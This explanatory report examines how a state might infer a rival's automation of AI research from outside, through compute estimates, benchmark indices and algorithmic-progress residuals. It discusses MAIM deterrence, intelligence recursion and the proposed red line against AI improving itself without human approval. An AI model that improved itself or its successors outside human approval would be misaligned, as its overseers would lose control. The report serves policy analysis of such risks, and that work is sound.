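# Inferring a rival state's AI research automation from its pace of algorithmic progress

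## What would a state be looking for, and why only from outside?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The companies that build the most capable models already give some of this work to AI, and a government may want to know how far a rival country's laboratories have done the same. It has no inspectors in those laboratories, and may have no informants there or copies of their records. It can still observe how quickly their models improve, how much computing hardware they use to achieve this, how often they release something new, what their scientists publish and whom they hire. An analyst tries to infer from this evidence how much of the research is automated.

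### Why a government would care

AI research differs from most other research because it can produce systems that do more of the research. A system that is good at AI research can help build a better one, which can do the same. Nobody knows how much this loop would speed up progress. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that the experts disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or level off as AI took on more of the work. They still ranked automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise, because a dramatic acceleration is possible even if its likelihood is disputed.

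Scientists have also worried about who would be in control. In 2024 an international group that included Turing Award recipients suggested, as a red line, that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

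### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned the worry into a theory of how states would behave. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime that resembles nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this threat is supposed to keep each side from trying. The sabotage can escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres. The development most likely to provoke it is what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with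 no human researchers, as opposed to AI that merely assists them.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that this activity matters so much because a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Critics had objected that a decisive lead is unlikely, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with fully automated research could scale up its efforts enough to widen the gap beyond months.

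Whether that reply holds depends on the size of the speed-up. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. In six months at that pace, a country would make as much progress as five years at the old rate would bring, while its rival made half a year's. If the pace only doubled, it would gain six months on its rival, which may be no more than the lead one side already has.

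MAIM also requires that states can tell when to be alarmed. The proposal relies on satellites, which can find large data centres, and on espionage, which it describes as relatively easy against today's laboratories. It predicts that inspections will follow, since a state that can threaten sabotage can demand them. Hendrycks has written that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible". *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes this remark but expresses doubt, as several other critics have, that rivals could monitor a line drawn at recursion.

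Satellite photographs of a data centre show its halls, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether a person or a program chose the experiment running there. Hendrycks and colleagues note that compute is physical and algorithms are not. A change in who does the research is closer to a change in algorithms. To find out who is doing the research, a state would need spies or inspectors, and it may have neither.

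Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes security at American laboratories as lax, which helps Chinese intelligence, and thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can examine the models closely even without access to the people who made them. Evidence from outside is therefore likely to matter most to Washington, although Beijing would need it too if American companies tightened their security.

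### Degrees of automation

Writers use the word "automation" for different things. CSET applies it to any use of AI that accelerates AI research. The companies often speak of "recursive self-improvement", and the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that their definitions range from any contribution by AI to improving models up to AI pursuing that goal entirely on its own. The differences between coding help, AI-led projects and full automation matter a good deal to a government deciding how worried to be.

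The mildest degree of research automation is coding help, where an engineer decides what to build and a model writes or corrects the program. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

AI-led projects go further, but people still direct them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. The company used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised it, so a person still had to decide that the task was worth doing.

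Under full automation, AI systems would choose the research questions, run and judge the experiments, and design their own successors, all without human researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this, "disruption would clearly be warranted."

A laboratory need not jump from one degree of automation to the next. MIRI's essay argues that AI's help to researchers will grow smoothly, so a state could creep towards full automation without ever taking a step large enough to justify a response. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball also expects no single event to mark the automation of AI research, and he expects nearly all of it to happen out of public view.

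### Where the leading laboratories stand in late 2026

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, reviewed the state of AI research automation in October 2026 for RAND, the American policy research organisation. Several leading laboratories report that AI now generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In terms of the degrees above, coding help is routine at these companies and full automation has not arrived, at least not in public view. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on what share of research AI performs, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far model improvements trace back to AI's ideas. They also consider it unclear how much AI is speeding up the work.

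One laboratory, Anthropic, has since let METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, examine it more closely. The examination lasted 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR judged that AI explained most of it, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the possible share at about 80%.

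Human researchers remained in control throughout and used AI largely as a research assistant. Anthropic's pace nearly doubled without full automation, so an analyst who detects a doubling in a rival's laboratory has not necessarily detected what MAIM is meant to deter.

METR reached its estimate with access that no foreign government can expect. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. Even then, the company removed a good deal from the published version, including what drives the speed-up, partly because it did not want to give others a roadmap. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens within the laboratories.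 The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Any attempt to infer automation from the pace of progress has to separate the contribution of hardware from the contribution of ideas. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, as researchers find better methods. Effective compute combines the two:

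effective compute = compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose a laboratory trains a model this year with 100 units of compute. By next year its researchers have found methods that reach the same performance with 25 units, so algorithmic progress is a factor of four. The laboratory has also doubled its hardware, and it uses 200 units to train its new model. That model performs as well as one trained by the old methods with 800 units. Effective compute has grown eightfold, because the hardware doubled and the methods became four times as efficient.

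An outside analyst does the same calculation in reverse. Test results suggest that the new model is as good as one built with the old methods and eight times the compute. Estimates of the rival's chips suggest that compute only doubled, which leaves a factor of four for better methods. If that factor were twelve the following year, something would have changed in how the laboratory does its research. Automation could explain the change, but so could an unusually good year for its human scientists.

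### Four signs and two standards

Automation might show itself in four ways to an observer without access:

- Capability outpaces compute. The rival's models improve faster than its hardware can explain, as in the example above.
- Models come out more often. If AI shortens the research behind each model, the gaps between releases may shrink.
- Research output per researcher rises. People who hand tasks to AI should get through more work, and some of it may surface as papers, code or patents.
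- Hiring changes. A company whose AI systems do the work of junior engineers may recruit fewer of them, or look for different skills.

None of these measures is much use until an analyst knows its noise and its lag. Noise is change in a measure from causes other than automation. A company may rush out a model because a competitor has just released one, or stop hiring because it is short of money. Measurement errors add to the noise. If the laboratory in the example actually quadrupled its compute, using a data centre the analyst missed, then its methods improved only by a factor of two, and half of the apparent algorithmic progress came from the extra hardware.

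Lag is the time between a change inside the laboratory and its first visible trace. It can arise when a company finishes training a model but doesn't release it right away. Three of the models that METR examined at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, and all three were still unreleased when METR's report came out in November. According to CSET's workshop report, companies across the industry often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

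Noise can lead a government to conclude that a rival has automated its research when it has not (a false alarm), or to overlook that it has (a missed detection). Arnold's article in AI Frontiers illustrates both mistakes with the United States and China. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and set sabotage plans in motion, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design and leave China to reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) unopposed. Something like the second mistake has already happened on a smaller scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built at considerably lower cost than its American counterparts, partly because of improved algorithms, and senior officials of two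 American administrations said they were surprised.

Unless its evidence improves, a government can raise fewer false alarms only by missing more cases of automation, and vice versa. The balance depends on how large and lasting a rise in a rival's pace it requires as proof. Waiting for more data helps with noise but takes time, and how much time there is depends on an untested estimate. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections allow months to years for full automation to produce superintelligence. If the sign lags by nine months, a government would learn of the change too late at the short end of that range, but with years left at the long end.

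## How is a rival's algorithmic progress calculated from outside?

Analysts calculate algorithmic progress indirectly, as a residual, which is the part of an improvement that extra compute does not account for. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, by subtracting the contribution of extra workers and machines from the growth in a country's output.

### The calculation

The method has four steps:

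1. Score the rival's best models from two dates on a common scale.
2. Convert the gain in score into growth in effective compute.
3. Estimate how much more compute the rival actually used for the newer model.
4. Divide the growth in effective compute by the growth in actual compute.

algorithmic progress = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in compute

If effective compute grows by a factor of 15 in a year and compute grows by a factor of 5, algorithms contributed the remaining factor of 3. These magnitudes are realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year and cites a range of 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency.

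Algorithmic progress is calculated as a residual, so errors in the estimates of effective compute and physical compute carry over into it. If the analyst is sure that effective compute grew 15x but knows only that physical compute grew between 3x and 8x, algorithmic progress could be anywhere from about 1.9x (15 ÷ 8) to 5x (15 ÷ 3). If effective compute may have grown anywhere from 10x to 20x, the range widens to between 1.25x (10 ÷ 8) and about 6.7x (20 ÷ 3).

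These factors compound, so a laboratory that doubles its pace makes two years' gains in one and goes from 3x a year to 9x. On that measure, 5x is about 46% faster than 3x, and 1.9x is about 43% slower. Uncertainty about the hardware alone could therefore make an ordinary year look like a large speedup or slowdown in research.

An analyst who always counts half of the rival's chips will still get the growth rate right, because both counts are wrong by the same proportion. Errors that change between the two dates do more harm, as when the rival opens a data centre that the analyst misses.

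### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability. Early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent ones would nearly all get full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. To follow progress over several years, an analyst has to combine many benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates algorithmic progress from outside using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which adapts item response theory from educational testing. Item response theory estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on which questions each person answered correctly (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). It can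 compare two pupils who sat different exams if enough other pupils sat both. The ECI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the questions.

The formula at its core is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 88%, and one unit below scores about 12%.

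Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since it would have too few links to the others. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande at zero and its slope at one. The public index uses a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions.

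The method makes no assumption about how capability changes with time or compute. This matters because an index that assumed more compute makes a better model could not show how much of an improvement came from something else.

Ho and colleagues departed from item response theory by using each model's average score on a benchmark, since results on individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence on their index, even though the questions were the same.

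The index also reduces each model to one number. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall scores, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A foreign laboratory that concentrated on the skills in the index would look stronger than it is, and its algorithmic progress would look faster.

### From scores to effective compute

A gain of so many points on an index is not yet a quantity of compute. Ho and colleagues made the conversion with a second equation:

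C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the compute used to train the model, k is how much capability increases as compute grows, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. Within a family b stays the same, so any difference in capability must come from compute.

Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average was 0.168. The capability of the world's best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With this k, the old methods would have needed about 26 times as much compute to make that gain. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year, so better algorithms were equivalent to about 6 times as much compute each year. That leaves a factor of 4 to 5 for growth in compute itself,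 which fits other estimates of how fast training compute has grown.

The result depends heavily on k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A gain of 0.55 units is equivalent to about 16 times as much effective compute with the first value and about 98 times as much with the second. If compute grew 5x, algorithmic progress was about 3x a year in the first case and nearly 20x in the second. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 value was so different. They were suspicious of it but kept it in the average because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

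If a Chinese laboratory had published several sizes of the same model, an analyst could estimate the slope, k, directly from them, provided they shared a training method. Otherwise, the analyst would have to use a slope from an American company's models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check the result without k. The researchers used about 7,000 versions of language models to estimate the score that a good developer could reach with a given amount of compute in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. With 10^24 FLOP, for example, the estimated attainable score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. If a rival's model scored far above the level for its supposed compute, either its developers had better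 methods or the compute estimate was too low.

### Estimating the rival's compute

Developers sometimes publish how much compute they used. When they do not, an outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the chips reached in practice. To convert compute into dollars for two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this share was between 15% and 35% in pretraining. For the same chips and run length, the higher value gives more than twice as much compute as the lower.

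The uncertainty has grown as companies have become more secretive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found little data on the training compute of models released since 2024. AI has begun to do a noticeable share of research in those years, so the calculation is least reliable for the period that matters most for detecting automation.

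### The published rates

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most writers round to 3. The estimate covers a period before companies began to put large amounts of compute into post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or problem-solver.

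Later estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed the literature and guessed that the rate was about 10x a year once post-training was included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16x to 60x a year, but it measured how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls for other developers.

| Source | What it measured | Yearly factor | Range |
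|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 3x | 2x to 6x (1.5x to 64x with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, models at the capability frontier | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | All training, author's best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of reaching a fixed score with open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3x | Varies strongly with the score |
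| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around a best guess of 20x |

Much of the difference comes from the methods. The 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is untrue. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Other researchers pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and draw a line through them. With few models, one unusual pair can make the slope implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year.

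The estimate also depends on which models researchers track. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose from 6x to 9x. The two groups can differ because a model can be very capable simply by using a lot of compute.

Comparisons of particular models tend to support the lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculated from this that algorithms had improved by 2x to 5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Neither comparison is very informative about the newest methods, because both use an old model as the target.

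A government that measured a rival's algorithmic progress at 8x a year would learn very little from that figure alone, because it falls within the range Ho and colleagues found for 2025, when people were still doing most of the research. Measuring how the rate changes over time, using the same method throughout, as in METR's study of Anthropic, would be more useful than any single rate.

### Why a trailing country gains quickly

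Algorithmic progress can mean two things, with different implications for automation. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best developers could achieve with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that somebody has already reached.

MIRI estimated algorithmic progress by tracing the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 per year at one score and almost 30,000 at another. The median was 16x per year, and a weighted mean was 57x, which MIRI rounded to 60x.

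In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic replied that such scattered results showed the method to be unreliable. He also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had made later improvements look too large. He withdrew that objection after the author removed both models and got a weighted mean of 44x and an unchanged median. The critic's and the author's forecasts turned out to be close. The critic expected somebody to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model within a year using around a thirteenth of its compute. He still thought that this kind of figure overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.

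Chinese companies are in a good position to catch up. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 had come from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. At MIRI's median rate of algorithmic progress, 16x a year, a developer seven months behind could match the leader with about a fifth of the compute. It would need about an eleventh at 60x a year and about half at the old rate of 3x.

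Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a laboratory with less compute can make up for it. Its researchers can invent better methods, as many have. They can also copy the leader's methods, with help from publications, gossip and newly hired staff. Followers benefit even from learning that something works, because they then know which experiments are worth running. After OpenAI released o1, the first model of its kind to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1.

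Distillation also reduces the compute a developer needs. The developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one, and the stronger model's training compute is not counted in the developer's total. In an early case, developers made a smaller version of Google's BERT that kept 97% of its capabilities for about 3% of the compute. Epoch thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

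Scarce compute can itself encourage efficiency, even if AI does none of the research. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how DeepSeek used a new kind of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, to come close to GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Chinese firms have also cut costs by storing the numbers inside their models with less precision.

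A Chinese laboratory that copies American work could show algorithmic progress of 16x a year without automating any of its research. If AI accelerated research at American companies, their Chinese imitators would appear to speed up too, since they would have more to copy. The same rate would be stronger evidence of automation if the rival had already taken the lead, because copying and distillation can bring a laboratory to the frontier but help it little in moving past it.

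### Gains that grow with the hardware

Dividing by the growth of compute assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on two designs for language models: the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time and was common before 2017, and the transformer, the design behind today's leading models.

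They trained both at several sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which took larger training runs. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26, the figures in Epoch AI's review. They also tried several smaller changes to the transformer, which together helped by about the same proportion at every size.

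Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. That switch and a later change in how developers balanced model size against the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their total for 2012 to 2023 was 3,360x, while the 2024 paper's was 22,000x. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments were tiny compared with commercial training runs.

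If they are right, extra hardware counts twice. A laboratory that used the same design every year but trained ever larger models would seem to be improving its algorithms, because its advantage over an older design would keep growing. The result also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model processes each word. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

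A sudden build-up of chips could therefore raise the residual some time after the chips had been counted. It could also make real discoveries easier. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents University of Chicago research which found that the most important past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If a country's algorithmic progress speeds up just after it expands its data centres, the extra compute could explain the change without any automation.

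### Spending outside the training run

The usual estimate of compute covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Other spending can also raise a model's score, and the calculation counts that gain as algorithmic progress.

When people use a reasoning model, it may write thousands of words of working before it answers, and each word takes compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute. Part of that gain came from better training methods and part from the extra work on each question. An analyst who can download the rival's model could limit the effect of the extra work by giving every model the same compute per question. This is harder to arrange with a closed model.

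Experiments are a larger expense than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Researchers find better algorithms largely through experiments, so a rival that triples its experiments may find more improvements without handing any more of the research to AI.

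Cunningham and colleagues suggest comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They treat effort as a combination of human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI workers, weighted by how much a laboratory spends on each. In their rough calibration, efficiency and effort both tripled each year. If algorithmic progress sped up while staff numbers and experiments grew no faster than before, automation would be a more plausible cause.

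Spending on AI workers would be the most direct evidence of automation, but Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much any laboratory spends. They quote one disclosure, from July 2026, in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An outside observer could not work out such a figure from the performance of OpenAI's models.

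Laboratories also buy better data. Ho argues in Epoch AI's review that data may explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and progress of 10x a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Their designs are probably too similar to explain a gain that large. The data changed more, from raw web pages to text that developers cleaned, selected or generated. A rival that spent heavily on human experts to write training material would therefore have a larger residual, even though people did the work.

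### Tests that strong models exhaust

Once a model answers nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is a poor measure of how much better the next model is. On the S-shaped curve in the ECI, moving from 98% to 99% takes more than 17 times as large a gain in capability as moving from 50% to 51%. On a benchmark with a slope of one, and with Ho and colleagues' average k, the move from 98% to 99% would correspond to about 66 times as much effective compute. A few badly worded questions or wrong answer keys could easily account for a one-point difference.

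The ECI reduces the problem by combining easy and difficult benchmarks, but the difficulty of a new, demanding benchmark is hard to estimate because most models score close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The index is therefore least certain at the top of the scale, where a government would look for signs of automated research.

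Benchmark scores can overstate or understate algorithmic progress. If developers train on questions like those in the benchmarks, scores may rise faster than general ability does. If a rival's models have already reached the top of the available tests, further improvement may hardly raise their scores. The analyst would then calculate a low rate of algorithmic progress even if the laboratory's research was speeding up.

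## How much faster would progress look if AI did the research?

To infer AI research automation from a rival's rate of progress, an outsider has to know how much automation would raise that rate. The increase is usually smaller than the gain in researchers' productivity. If AI made every engineer at a laboratory four times as productive, its models would probably improve less than four times as fast, because research also depends on compute and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

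### Labour, compute and diminishing returns

Most estimates start from a production function, an equation that relates the output of a process to its inputs. In AI research the inputs are labour, meaning the work of planning, programming and analysing experiments, and the compute that runs those experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a simple version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

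speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity starts at 1, its level without help from AI. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.5 (2^0.55), because the researchers still have the same compute for their experiments. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible.

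Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. In it, extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, though less and less efficiently. If labour cannot replace experiments so easily, the speed-up has a ceiling. For example, if a project spends 55% of its time on people's work and 45% waiting for experiments to finish, researchers who worked four times as fast would complete it 1.7 times as quickly, and infinitely fast researchers only 2.2 times as quickly. CSET calls this pattern Amdahl's law, after a computer science principle about how one slow part holds back a whole system. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive.

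Diminishing returns can make a speed-up fade. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Efficiency that starts at 1 rises to 3, 9 and 27, gaining 2, 6 and 18 units. The simplest equation that fits this pattern makes each year's gain proportional to that year's effort. If AI then permanently doubled research effort, the gains would become 4, 12 and 36, and efficiency would rise from 1 to 5, 17 and 53. Algorithmic progress would jump from 3x to 5x in the first year, then drop to 3.4x in the second and 3.1x in the third. To sustain the faster pace, AI would have to keep multiplying research effort. Greenblatt's equation gives the speed-up at the moment the new tools arrive and doesn't include this fading.

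### What a fourfold gain in productivity is worth

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. But Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40x.

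Greenblatt doubts that the staff were four times as productive, but he calculated how much faster progress would be if they were. With a labour exponent of 0.55, quadrupling labour would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). A labour exponent of 0.3 would give 1.3x overall, and 0.7 would give 2.1x.

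A simple formula makes the two positions easier to compare:

progress multiplier = uplift^a

Anthropic and Greenblatt did not publish values for *a*, but their statements imply them. If 40x doubles the pace, *a* is about 0.19. If 4x gives 1.75x, *a* is about 0.40. The table's figures follow from those two values.

| Uplift | Progress multiplier, Anthropic's view (a = 0.19) | Progress multiplier, Greenblatt's view (a = 0.40) |
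|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.3x | 1.75x |
| 5.6x | 1.4x | 2x |
| 10x | 1.5x | 2.5x |
| 40x | 2x | 4.4x |

In Greenblatt's full calculation, the pace doubles at 5.3x, slightly below the 5.6x in the table, because the simple formula does not treat training compute separately. He says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which the pace doubles at around 8x. He thinks a real uplift of 40x would much more than double the pace, and suspects that Anthropic either relies on its own unpublished model or does not take its survey figure literally.

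METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI, fits the higher exponent more easily, because it would require an uplift of about 5x if a were 0.40 and about 30x if a were 0.19.

An outside analyst would see a larger change in algorithmic progress than in overall capability. In Greenblatt's 4x case, a rival's scores on a capability index would rise 1.75 times as fast, while its algorithmic progress would be 2.15 times as fast, going from 3x a year to roughly 10x. The 10x figure would stand out only by comparison with the rival's earlier rate.

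### What "four times as productive" means

The two exponents may not describe the same kind of uplift. Greenblatt is referring to what he calls serial labour acceleration. A laboratory has 4x serial labour acceleration if it would be equally happy to keep its present AI tools or to have no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An employee who says "4x" may mean something weaker, such as that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Some of those tasks may not have been worth doing by hand. A fourfold increase in staff would also be worth less than the same staff working four times as fast.

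Anthropic did not publish the survey question, so outsiders cannot tell which of these the staff had in mind. Greenblatt guessed that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x, which gives a progress multiplier of roughly 1.2x. He thought Anthropic employees who had studied the matter would also put the labour acceleration nearer 1.5x than 4x. In a smaller Anthropic survey, one of 18 people said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

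METR has found similar gaps between measures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but may be of limited use. Angels Den, an outlet for start-up investors, reports that the median respondent claimed to work 3x as fast and to produce 1.4x to 2x as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they were probably more interested in AI than most.

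METR (2026) analyzed the work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimated that the tool had saved them time by factors of about 1.5 to 13. The author believed that the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because finishing certain tasks ten times as fast does not necessarily create ten times as much value.

Other evidence suggests that some estimates are too low. METR (2026) ran an experiment in which developers did about half of their tasks without AI. Many of the keenest AI users refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that its measured uplift was probably a lower bound. Separately, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated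 that this implied a researcher uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

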